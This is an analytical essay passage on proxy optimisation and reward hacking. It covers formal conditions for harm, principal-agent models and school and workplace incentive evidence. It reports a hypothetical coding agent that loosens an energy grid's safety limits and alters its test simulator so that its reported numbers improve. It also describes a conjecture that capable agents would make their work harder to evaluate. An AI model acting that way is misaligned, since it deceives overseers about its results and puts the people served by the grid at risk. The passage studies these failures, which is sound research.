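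The second objection is right about proxy failure in general, but it doesn't count against the theorem as an answer to the question of unlimited harm. If utility has a floor, harm can't be unlimited, so a condition that guarantees unlimited harm has to exclude utility functions with a floor. We can extend the theorem to these functions by requiring the set A(ℓ) to be closed and bounded only for levels above the floor, instead of for every level. The sigmoid example meets this condition. The same argument as before then shows that a low enough bound on an omitted feature brings true utility as close to the floor as we like (own derivation). The revised condition depends only on the ranking of states, but we still can't use it to predict harm without knowing how low the actual bounds are.

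### Catastrophe when value is bounded

A limited loss can still be catastrophic. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies proxies in a model where true value always lies between −1 and 1. The model has no omitted features, resource constraint or lower bounds. An agent knows how its environment works and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected proxy value. The proxy can be any imperfect description of what the designer wants.

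Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes and is usually useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second is highly capable but pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The researchers assume that the first agent does far better by the designer's standards. They set a safety threshold between the two results and call performance below it catastrophic.

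One example is a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The reported numbers improve while the risk of a major blackout grows. One could also describe this proxy as a subset proxy that omits the grid's protection against rare failures.

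Their main theorem concerns how much information a safe proxy must contain about what the designer wants. Write V for the safety threshold and q for the average true value achieved by pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. Let p be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over possible environments. A proxy that keeps performance at or above V must then contain at least

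D(V, q) ÷ p bits,

where D(V, q) = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)).

The first factor, D(V, q), reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by p raises the requirement because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy must in effect contain a long list of alternatives. A proxy with less information than this leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough.

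Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives a minimum of only about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, when V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p is one in a billion. For D(V, q) alone to reach a terabyte, q would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion (own calculations). The theorem is compatible with either figure, and Marklund and colleagues don't estimate V, q or p from any real system.

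The theorem also makes the very strong assumption that the true values of different outcomes are independent, which would mean that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, the values of different groups are independent, and p becomes the highest chance of reaching any one group. The paper argues that p could stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. But that depends on how broad the groups are. If one group covered every outcome in which the grid stays on and its protections work, a capable agent might be able to reach it at least half the time. With the same V and q, the minimum would then be only about 8 bits (own calculation).

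## Testing whether the result is worse than the best state or the starting state

Results about unlimited or catastrophic harm don't settle whether a particular proxy, such as a department's publication count, will leave things worse. Neth approaches this more modest question with an argument in three lines:

1. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their lower bounds.
2. It is bad if all the omitted features are at their lower bounds.
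3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The first line is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. The second needs support, because an end state with no beauty can be the best one available, as it is when happiness matters twenty times as much as beauty. Neth's condition Minimal Balance makes the second line true if "bad" means worse than the best feasible state, and his stronger condition, Actual Balance, makes it true if "bad" means worse than the starting state.

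### Minimal Balance

Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps some omitted feature above its lower bound:

if s maximises u among feasible states, then sₖ > bₖ for some omitted feature k.

A state that maximises the proxy has every omitted feature at its bound, so under Minimal Balance it can't be a best state. Ideal proxy loss, the shortfall from the best attainable true utility, is therefore positive. In the two-feature example, the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), which includes plenty of beauty, so Minimal Balance holds for the proxy x.

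We can often check the condition without finding the best state. Some states use the whole budget and have every omitted feature at its bound. If moving a little budget from a measured feature to an omitted one would raise true utility in every such state, none of them is the best. At (4.25, 0), a small amount of budget adds 19 times as much beauty as happiness, and both count equally towards true utility, so moving some budget to beauty would raise it (own derivation). The department can apply the same test by asking whether an hour spent on originality would do more good than the last hour spent on another variation of the same paper.

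To make the condition plausible, Neth compares features to people bargaining over fixed resources. Maximising true utility leads to the best settlement for everyone, while maximising the proxy leads to the best one for the people present. Minimal Balance then means that the best settlement for everyone gives something to at least one absent person. Neth notes that this fits John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining, where the solution maximises the product of everyone's gains, which is zero if anyone gains nothing.

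The comparison works well when the omitted features are the well-being of people whom a policy doesn't count. It is weaker for a feature like beauty, which deserves a share only for what it adds to true utility. If true utility is a weighted sum, the best settlement can give a feature nothing without being unfair to anyone.

### Why Compactness doesn't settle the matter

Minimal Balance and Compactness, the condition for unlimited harm, are logically independent. Neth shows this with one example for each direction. In the first, the feasible states are those with

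2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,  x ≥ 0  and  y ≥ 0.

True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Compactness holds for the same reason as in the original two-feature example. But increasing x uses so much of the budget that the best state has x = 0. Even then, the x term uses 2⁰⁺³ = 8 of the budget, leaving 12 for y. The best state is about (0, 3.58), with a true utility of 7.17, and maximising y leads to the same state. Minimal Balance fails, and the ideal proxy loss is zero.

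Whether Minimal Balance holds here depends on the lower bound of x. If x could fall to −1, the best state would have x at about −0.26 and a true utility of 7.21. Maximising y would push x down to −1, where true utility is 7. Minimal Balance would then hold, with an ideal loss of about 0.21 (own calculations). Compactness holds either way because its definition ignores the lower bounds.

Neth uses the sigmoid version of the two-feature example to show that Minimal Balance can hold without Compactness. Utility has a lower bound in this version, so Compactness fails, but the best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), so Minimal Balance holds.

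Unlike Compactness, Minimal Balance also depends on the proxy. In the example with x + y ≤ 5 and true utility x + 2y, the best state is (0, 5) if both lower bounds are zero. Minimal Balance fails if the proxy measures only y, because the best state contains none of the omitted feature, x. It holds if the proxy measures only x, because the best state does contain y. Maximising x then gives a true utility of 5, when 10 was available (own calculation).

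### Actual Balance

Someone choosing between optimising a proxy and doing nothing may not mind if the result falls short of the best state. For example, maximising happiness from a starting state of (2, 2) leaves the world slightly better off, even though Minimal Balance holds.

Actual Balance brings in the starting state, written s⁰. It holds if there is an omitted feature k such that

s⁰ₖ > bₖ, and u(s⁰) > u(s) for every feasible state s with sₖ = bₖ.

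Actual Balance holds when the world currently has more than the minimum of feature k, and no feasible world with the minimum of it would be as good as the current one. Some reduction in feature k could still be an improvement. For example, a department might do better research overall by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant. Actual Balance requires only that no number of papers could compensate for losing all significance.

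Maximising the proxy takes feature k to its bound, so Actual Balance implies that true utility ends below where it started. The actual proxy loss is at least u(s⁰) minus the highest true utility of any feasible state with feature k at its bound (own derivation).

Actual Balance entails Minimal Balance. A best feasible state s has u(s) ≥ u(s⁰), because the starting state s⁰ is also feasible. Under Actual Balance, every feasible state with feature k at its bound has a true utility below u(s⁰). So feature k, an omitted feature, must be above its bound in s, as Minimal Balance requires.

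The reverse doesn't hold, as the two-feature example shows. The best feasible state without beauty is (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds if the starting state is (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but fails if it is (2, 2), where true utility is 4.

In this example, optimising the proxy gives a worse result than the starting state whenever the starting state has a true utility above 4.25. Such states make up about 42 per cent of the area of feasible states and include every state that uses the whole budget, except the two corners with no happiness or no beauty (own calculations). Someone who starts at (2, 2) gains from optimising the proxy because 12 of the 20 units of budget were unused.

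### Computing the two losses

The table gives the ideal and actual proxy losses for the two-feature example and for the recommendation service, whose proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. Each recommendation state lists revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being in that order (own calculations).

| Starting state | True utility at start | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss | Actual Balance |
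|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, (3, 3) | 6 | 2.40 | 1.75 | Holds |
| Two features, (2, 2) | 4 | 2.40 | −0.25 | Fails |
| Recommendation, (2, 3, 5, 6) | 16 | 5.86 | 1.86 | Fails |
| Recommendation, (3, 3, 6, 6) | 18 | 5.86 | 3.86 | Holds |
| Recommendation, (2, 2, 4, 4) | 12 | 5.86 | −2.14 | Fails |

The ideal loss is the same for every starting state of an example, because neither the best state nor the end state changes. It exceeds the actual loss by the room for improvement at the start, which is 6.64 − 6 = 0.64 from (3, 3). The less room there is, the closer the actual loss is to the ideal loss.

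In the third row, the service ends up worse than it started even though Actual Balance fails. The condition requires that losing a single omitted feature be enough to make the result worse than the start. If only diversity falls to zero, the other three features can each reach about 5.77, giving a true utility of 17.32, which is higher than the initial 16. The same is true if only well-being falls to zero. But the proxy omits both features, and losing both lowers true utility to 14.14.

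A weaker condition handles this case: every feasible state with all the omitted features at their bounds is worse than the starting state. It still guarantees an actual loss and entails Minimal Balance by the same proof (own derivation). But Neth's version has the advantage that, if it holds for one feature, it rules out every proxy that omits that feature, whatever else the proxy includes. For example, starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), even a service that measured everything except diversity would end at 17.32 if it maximised the plain sum of the rest, a loss of 0.68 (own calculation).

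Both losses are harder to define when several states tie for the highest proxy value. Neth suggests using the tied state with the lowest true utility, or assigning probabilities to the different paths.

### Losses in a simulated pandemic

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports results that let us estimate both losses for a trained AI system. In one experiment, the system sets the level of lockdown restrictions in a simulation of COVID-19. The true objective includes the political cost of some decisions, but the system's proxy leaves it out.

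The existing policy scored −12.26 on the true objective. A system trained only on the proxy scored −29.57, and one trained on the true objective scored −2.65. The proxy-trained system therefore scored about 17.3 below the existing policy (the actual loss) and about 26.9 below the system trained on the true objective (the ideal loss; own arithmetic). These scores are medians over five training runs, and the proxy-trained system's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.86. The ideal loss could be larger, because training on the true objective doesn't always find the best policy. For example, in a simpler experiment with a robot that waters tomatoes, some systems trained on a proxy with added restraints outscored the system trained on the true objective.

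Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if it is worse than what the existing, or base, policy would achieve. They reason that the designer may then do better to keep the base policy. This test resembles actual proxy loss, but its baseline is a way of acting, whereas Neth's is a fixed state of the world. The difference matters in a pandemic, because infections spread whether or not anyone optimises. In a changing world, we should compare the result with what would have happened without the optimisation.

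Researchers who study catastrophe also disagree about the baseline. Cross and colleagues use the best attainable value. They call an objective catastrophic to a given degree if maximising it eventually keeps expected human value at or below some ceiling, whatever the initial probabilities of different states. Their definition therefore doesn't depend on the starting state. They call the gap between the best value and the ceiling the "maximum regret", but it is the minimum regret, because value can fall below the ceiling.

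Marklund and colleagues use a baseline they call contemporary value, which is closer to the starting state. For the coding agent on the energy grid, this is the value of running the grid as people run it now. By defining catastrophe against this baseline, they assume the starting state is worth protecting, which seems reasonable for a working energy grid.

### How much each condition assumes about utility

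The conditions differ in how much they depend on the numerical scale of utility, which matters to anyone who doubts that goodness can be measured in numbers. Neth makes this precise by asking which changes to the utility function don't affect whether each condition holds.

| Condition | Changes to u that never make the condition fail | What u must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant (positive affine) | How large the differences between states are |
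| Actual Balance | Any change that keeps the order of states | Which states are better than which |
| Minimal Balance | Any change that keeps the same best feasible states | Which feasible states are best |

Actual Balance consists of a fact about the starting state and a list of comparisons of the form u(s⁰) > u(s), and any change to u that preserves order preserves all of these comparisons. Minimal Balance depends on utility only through which states are best, so a change to u that leaves the best states the same doesn't affect it.

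Actual Balance does not require a complete order of states. Someone may have no idea how to compare a gain for Ann with a loss for Ben and still be sure that the present is better than any feasible world in which Ben's well-being is at its minimum, and this judgement is enough for Actual Balance.

Anyone who wants to know how much harm a proxy does, for instance to decide whether better measurement is worth its cost, needs to know how large the differences in utility are. Applying the sigmoid function to x + y doesn't change the sign of any loss, so optimising the proxy still does harm from (3, 3) and good from (2, 2). But the ratio of the ideal loss to the actual loss from (3, 3) falls from 1.37 to about 1.10 (own calculation).

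Neth takes these weaker requirements as evidence that his conditions are plausible. The weaker requirements let more people accept the conditions without accepting a precise scale of value, but they don't make the conditions more likely to hold in a given case. Minimal Balance assumes the least about the utility function, yet it concerns the best feasible state, which nobody may ever have seen. It is probably easier to compare the present with a department that publishes only worthless papers.

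### Does Actual Balance assume the harm it predicts?

Actual Balance is nearly the same as the conclusion it is used to prove. By the first theorem, the optimiser ends in a state with feature k at its bound, and Actual Balance requires all such states to be worse than the start. With one measured and one omitted feature, the best state without the omitted feature is the state the optimiser reaches, so Actual Balance is equivalent to a positive actual proxy loss. Minimal Balance has a similar problem. Whenever the proxy measures only one feature, Minimal Balance holds exactly when the ideal loss is positive (own derivations).

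The conditions are still useful, because people can have grounds for accepting them before they know what the optimiser will do. A head of department can judge that research with no significance would be worse than the department's current research, even if she can't predict how her colleagues will respond to a publication target. The theorem then shows that relentlessly pursuing the publication count leads to research with no significance.

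But Actual Balance is better suited to checking whether harm will occur than to explaining why. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account in terms of sensitivity explains more, because it traces the harm to measured features that take more and more resources to increase, or add less and less value, as they grow.

### How good is the starting state?

Whether Actual Balance is plausible depends on how good things are already. Neth defends it with Chesterton's Fence, a parable by G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton advises leaving it up until the reformer knows why someone put it there. Neth argues that the world may be far from ideal, but there is some reason for the way things are, so we shouldn't change it radically while we can't measure everything that matters.

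Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn a similar idea into an algorithm. They argue that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want". In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention that a vase is in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room, so the robot infers that she took care not to break it and goes around it.

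Their experiments also show a limit of this inference. When the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, and the robot knew where she had started, the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. The state of the world reflects only preferences that people have had occasion to act on. A starting state can also be evidence that people want something changed. In another experiment, the robot saw a basket with some apples in it and inferred that Alice wanted more apples picked. The researchers had to tell the robot how its surroundings worked, because otherwise it would be hard to work out which features people had created.

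The fence defence for subset proxies is strongest when the proxy is new and people have shaped the starting state with the omitted features in mind. But if a department has already chased its publication count for ten years, the present state reflects the proxy as much as anything its members value. Significance may be close to its minimum, leaving little for Actual Balance to protect.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stipulate a good starting state for their recommendation service. From a less balanced start, optimising the proxy could raise true utility instead of lowering it, even if the starting state used the whole budget. Suppose community well-being begins at about 9.85 and the other three features at 1. True utility is then 12.85, and maximising revenue plus engagement quality raises it to 14.14 (own calculation). Utility rises even though the service loses nearly all its community well-being,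 because it had put far too much of its budget there.

### A proxy that helped weak schools

In Texas high schools in the 1990s, the effect of optimising a proxy seems to have depended on the starting state. From 1993, the state rated each public high school largely on how many pupils passed its tests, and a school rated Low-Performing risked layoffs or closure. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed pupils into adulthood to see how this pressure affected them. The state kept raising the pass rates it required, so the researchers could compare year groups in the same school under different amounts of pressure.

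*When Does Accountability Work?*, the researchers' own account for a wider audience in Education Next, reports results for pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade, two years before the main test. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, the pressure made these pupils 1.3 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, and they earned about $300 a year more at age 25. In stronger schools trying to reach the higher rating of Recognized, similar pupils became 0.7 points less likely to earn a degree and earned $748 a year less.

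This fits the pattern in the examples. The weaker schools had a lot of room to improve. Their average eighth-grade maths pass rate was 56 per cent, compared with 84 per cent in the stronger schools. Raising their test results meant teaching more maths, which many pupils needed. Pursuing a target that omits most of education can still improve a school that is failing to teach basic skills.

The case isn't a clean test of the starting state, though, because the schools also differed in size. The weaker schools had larger year groups with many struggling pupils, so they could raise their pass rate only by helping a lot of them. In the stronger schools, a few pupils could decide the rating. Education Next reports that low scorers there became more than twice as likely to be newly classed as having special educational needs, which kept their results out of the school's rating. These pupils then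 took less demanding courses. The stronger schools raised the measured pass rate by changing who counted towards it, and the model of features and budgets doesn't cover this kind of manipulation.

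## Checking whether measured and omitted features compete

In the numerical examples so far, raising the proxy eventually meant reducing an omitted feature. This must happen in the model, because every feature uses some of the budget and the optimiser can choose any combination within it. Some AI safety researchers object that real optimisers rarely have that much freedom, and that many of the things people value are hard to change independently.

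### Features that rise together

The objection starts from the fact that people and machines choose actions rather than states of the world, and one action usually changes many features at once. A good lesson on fractions raises test scores, but it may also leave pupils more confident and curious. Many valued features therefore rise and fall together across the states that are easy to reach. The more features the proxy covers, the harder it is for the optimiser to find an action that raises all of them and still neglects the rest.

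If the same good lesson raises both test scores and curiosity, making the pupils less curious frees no resources for raising their scores, so the theorem on omitted features doesn't apply.

How hard it is to separate two features depends on what the optimiser knows how to do, though. Suppose a school has ten hours to fill and true utility is test scores plus curiosity. An hour of good teaching raises each by 2. If that is the only method the staff know, maximising test scores also maximises true utility, which rises by 40. Then they discover drilling with past papers, which raises scores by 3 an hour and lowers curiosity by 1. If they care only about scores, they drill for all ten hours, and true utility rises by only 20 (own example).

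The staff could instead maximise test scores plus w times curiosity, where the correct value of w is 1. An hour of teaching adds 2 + 2w to this proxy and an hour of drilling adds 3 − w, so teaching adds at least as much as drilling if w is 1/3 or more. A third method, teaching tricks for guessing multiple-choice answers, might raise scores by 4 an hour and lower curiosity by 1. To keep the staff on ordinary teaching, w would then have to be at least 2/3 (own calculations).

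| Methods the staff know | Smallest safe w | Largest safe error in w |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0 | 1 |
| Teaching and drilling | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Teaching, drilling and guessing tricks | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The researchers who raise the objection accept this consequence. They argue that at any fixed level of capability, a proxy can be somewhat wrong and still lead to good results, but the tolerable error shrinks as capability grows. They don't conclude that the results must be bad, because AI systems that learn their objectives from human feedback may also get better at representing what people want. The outcome depends on whether the proxy improves faster than the tolerable error shrinks, and the researchers don't estimate either rate.

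A proxy that leaves out curiosity has w = 0, so it is safe only in the first row of the table. Better learning from feedback would help the school only if someone could judge how curious the pupils are, and perhaps nobody can measure that.

A harsher objection than the NeurIPS reviewer's complaint about the strict-increase assumptions is that trade-offs are so often avoidable in reality that the model is only a useful metaphor and can't predict when a proxy will fail. But a proxy can be unsafe even without a trade-off. An optimiser that gains nothing from destroying an omitted feature also gains nothing from protecting it, and may leave it at whatever level results from the easiest way to get a high score.

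### Correlations under pressure

Neth uses the theorem on omitted features, which also covers correlated proxies, to explain why correlated features stop being correlated when one of them is maximised. Two features x and y may have risen and fallen together for years before anyone maximised y. Once someone does, the optimiser moves any resources that x uses to y, because they could raise y instead.

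This explanation still assumes that x and y compete for resources, so it can't be used against someone who denies that they do. It does work against arguments that rely on correlations from habit. People who walk a lot may also see more of their friends because they like to walk in company, but someone chasing a step count can walk alone. Other correlations come from the way an action works. Walking exercises the heart whatever the walker's motive, but a higher step count needn't mean more exercise, because the walker could fasten the pedometer to a dog. To tell which correlations will last, we need to know what people could do, not just what they have done so far.

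The same point applies to small amounts of optimisation. Neth calls a proxy locally valid if raising it near the starting state also raises true utility, and he hopes careful designers can at least achieve that. But if the optimiser can move features in any direction, no subset proxy is locally valid at a state where an omitted feature is above its lower bound. From (2, 2) in the two-feature example, an optimiser could raise happiness by 0.01 and lower beauty by 0.05, which raises the proxy and lowers true utility. Such moves exist however small the steps are (own derivation). A subset proxy can be locally valid only if such moves are impossible or the optimiser has no reason to make them.

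### Actions that don't compete

Economists have studied a similar question for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as a worker, to act in her interest, but can pay only for what she can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe this as a clear analogue of the AI alignment problem, because the reward function a designer writes usually differs from what people value. Two economic models of the problem are especially useful here because they treat competition between tasks differently.

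The first comes from the economist George Baker. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which comes from random noise in the measure, and its distortion. Distortion is the mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions that create value.

A worker chooses how much of each of several actions to take, written as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Three formulas describe the results:

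value to the employer = f·a = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ

performance measure = g·a = g₁a₁ + … + gₙaₙ

cost to the worker = |a|²/2 = (a₁² + … + aₙ²)/2.

One unit of action i creates fᵢ units of value and adds gᵢ to the measure. The employer pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of the measure. The worker increases each action until the extra bonus, b × gᵢ, equals the extra cost, aᵢ, so the worker chooses a = bg.

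Suppose there are four equally valuable actions and the measure registers only the first two, so that f = (1, 1, 1, 1) and g = (1, 1, 0, 0). The worker then chooses (b, b, 0, 0). This creates value of 2b at a cost of b², which leaves a surplus of

2b − b².

The employer and worker share the surplus, and the salary only determines how they divide it. The surplus is highest at b = 1, where it equals 1, and is negative above b = 2. If the worker took all four actions at a level of 1, value would be 4, cost would be 2 and the surplus would be 2. The best bonus on this measure therefore achieves half the ideal surplus, even without noise.

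The two omitted actions are at zero for every b, including b = 0, because the worker in this model does nothing without pay, so the bonus can't reduce them. The harm comes from excessive work on the rewarded actions. At b = 3, the worker does three units of each, and every unit beyond the first burdens the worker more than it benefits the employer. The value to the employer alone is 2b, which keeps rising with b. The harm falls on the worker's own time and comfort, which the measure also leaves out and which do compete with every action.

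More generally, the best bonus is f·g ÷ |g|², and the share of the ideal surplus it achieves is

(f·g)² ÷ (|f|² |g|²).

Paying for the measure helps only if f·g is positive, meaning that the actions that raise the measure do more good than harm overall. Suppose the worker finds a fifth action that adds 1 to the measure and destroys 2 units of value, such as pressing customers into purchases they will regret. Then f·g falls from 2 to 0, and any positive bonus makes the surplus negative (own calculations). As in the school example, the harm arises because the worker has found a new way to raise the same measure.

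### Tasks that draw on the same effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a model in which work on one task can make another task harder. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing so they could teach the basic skills on the test, and thought a fixed wage would be better.

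In their model of this dispute, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the school measures with some noise, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which it can't measure at all. Pupils benefit by B(t₁, t₂), and the teacher bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂). Teachers are willing to do some work on thinking skills without a bonus. If both kinds of effort are positive at the best arrangement, the best bonus on basic skills is

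α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes extra effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of noise in the test. The denominator is never below 1, so noise can only weaken the bonus.

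The numerator is the benefit of one more unit of effort on the measured task, basic skills, minus the benefit lost because that effort competes with the unmeasured task, thinking skills (own derivation). Since the school pays nothing for thinking skills, the teacher works on them only until further effort would be a burden. When a bonus adds one unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher changes effort on thinking skills by −C₁₂/C₂₂ to return to that point.

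Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the test has no noise. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1. If each unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit of effort on thinking skills, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, so that each unit of effort on basic skills adds half a unit on thinking skills, the best bonus rises to 1.5. If thinking skills matter three times as much and the displacement is still half a unit, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (own calculations), so a positive bonus does harm. A negative bonus is hardly practical if teachers can lower test scores without losing anything themselves, so the school should then pay no bonus.

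The formula contains C₁₂ but no corresponding term for how the two tasks combine in value. Basic skills and creative thinking may be far more valuable together than apart, but they still compete for a teacher's time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give an extreme case in which a fixed wage is best. A building contractor divides effort between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. How burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total effort, and he is happy to work up to a certain amount without a bonus. At a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his effort, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads him to put all his effort into speed. He then pays no attention to detail, which makes the job worthless to the homeowner.

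For example, if the contractor is happy to work 40 hours and the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on detail, an even split is worth 400. A penny bonus for speed moves all 40 hours to speed, which reduces the value to zero (own example). Such a small bonus is enough because the contractor is indifferent between the two tasks. A contractor who took some pride in the detail would need a larger bonus before abandoning it, so the example supports a fixed wage most strongly when the omitted task is essential and easy to drop.

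Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronic components firms, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent representatives. This fits the model if salespeople also build customer goodwill that nobody can measure, because an employer can pay a fixed wage and avoid rewarding quick sales at the expense of goodwill. They also cite fast food, where franchise owners kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This evidence shows which contracts firms choose, but those choices could have other explanations, and it doesn't show that goodwill fell where commissions were high.

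Competition can also depend on how people organise the work. If different teachers taught basic skills and higher-order thinking at different times of the day, a bonus for teaching basic skills would no longer draw effort away from higher-order thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, as far as possible. An employer can't do this when a single task has both easily measured and hard-to-measure aspects, such as the length and quality of an essay.

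### AI agents with limited evaluation

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI agents. An agent's work has N dimensions of quality, but its evaluators measure only K of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all N dimensions, with diminishing returns on each. It gives each unmeasured dimension a weight of (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true weight and λ is between 0 and 1. It gives each measured dimension a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward for that dimension. The parameter λ represents how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and a low value means that the agent has largely adopted the designer's priorities.

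They first show that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than would be ideal, and that the overall result is worse than the ideal. For example, suppose there is one measured and one unmeasured dimension, both with a true weight of 1, the reward weight is 1, λ = 0.5, and quality is the square root of effort. With 100 units of effort, the ideal split is 50 to 50, but the agent puts 80 into the measured dimension and 20 into the unmeasured one. Total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1 (own calculation).

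This is an ideal loss, and does not show whether the agent does worse than before. If the agent had earlier split 60 units of effort evenly, its total quality would have been 11.0, so its work would since have improved.

Wang and Huang assume that total effort is fixed and that each unit of it improves only one dimension, so the dimensions compete for effort. They acknowledge that effort may improve several dimensions at once, and argue that this reduces the distortion without removing it. The reduction can be large. In the same example, if λ is so close to 1 that nearly all the effort goes to the measured dimension, total quality is about 29 per cent below the ideal. If effort on the measured dimension also improved the unmeasured one, at twice the rate at which it improved the measured one, the shortfall would be about 5 per cent (own calculation).

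Wang and Huang describe the distortion as inevitable, but their result needs a condition they do not state, such as that the first bit of effort on every dimension is extremely productive. Suppose quality on each dimension is the logarithm of one plus effort, the measured dimension matters twenty times as much as the unmeasured one, and there are 10 units of effort. The ideal is to spend all 10 on the measured dimension, and an agent rewarded for that dimension does so, so nothing is lost (own example). The missing condition has the same role as Neth's Minimal Balance, which requires the best state to keep some omitted feature above its minimum.

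They also propose an index, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the true weight, and claim that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. This can fail when two or more dimensions are measured, because measured dimensions also compete with each other. Suppose there are three dimensions with equal true weight, square-root quality and λ = 0.5. The reward is 1.1 times the true weight for the first dimension, 10 times for the second and zero for the third. The first dimension's index is 1.05, but it receives about 3.5 per cent of the effort when it should receive a third (own calculation).

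A second result concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A team that evaluates five dimensions per tool would cover 50 of the 55 dimensions (91 per cent) but only 500 of the 5,050 (10 per cent) (own arithmetic). Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

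They conclude that the distortion also grows, but this doesn't follow from their first result, which compares the agent only with the ideal, not with agents whose evaluations cover more or fewer dimensions. Thousands of unmeasured interactions could matter less in total than one measured dimension. They also mistakenly treat a single overall score as covering one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator is. But true utility is a single number, and an agent that maximised it would neglect nothing (own observation). The distortion depends on which features the score responds to, and how strongly.

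Wang and Huang present the paper's claims about very capable agents as conjectures. They suggest that above some threshold of capability, an agent would spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate, so making it still more capable could lower the value of its work. They offer a partial argument and admit that they haven't verified one of the conditions it needs. In the results they try to prove for a fixed set of tools, a more capable agent has more effort to spend but never discovers a new way to separate measured from unmeasured quality. These results therefore don't establish that the tolerable error shrinks with capability.

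Wang and Huang propose giving the same AI model different numbers of tools and measuring how its performance changes on dimensions that nobody rewards, but they report no experiments. (Experiments with other AI systems are a separate matter.)

The four models make different assumptions about competition, which leads to different predictions about the omitted feature or task.

| Model | What the tasks or features share | What happens to what the measure omits |
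|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | A budget that the optimiser can move freely between features | It ends at its lower bound |
| Baker | Nothing, since each action has its own cost | It stays at zero, where it was without a bonus |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom, the contractor | One stock of effort that serves either task equally well | It drops to zero at any positive bonus |
| Wang and Huang | A fixed total of effort | It gets no more effort than would be ideal, and usually less |

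### Evidence from pay for performance

To find out which model fits a real case, researchers need data on the features that the scheme doesn't reward. Such data are rare, since schemes often leave features out because they are hard to measure. Two well-known studies, one of family doctors and one of factory workers, measured both rewarded and unrewarded features.

The United Kingdom's Quality and Outcomes Framework, introduced in 2004, pays general practices for particular clinical activities, such as checks on patients with chronic diseases. In *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities*, published in the BMJ in 2011, Tim Doran and colleagues followed 23 rewarded activities and 19 unrewarded ones in 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. They used data from the years before the scheme to project how often practices would have carried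 out each activity without it, and compared this with how often they did in its first three years.

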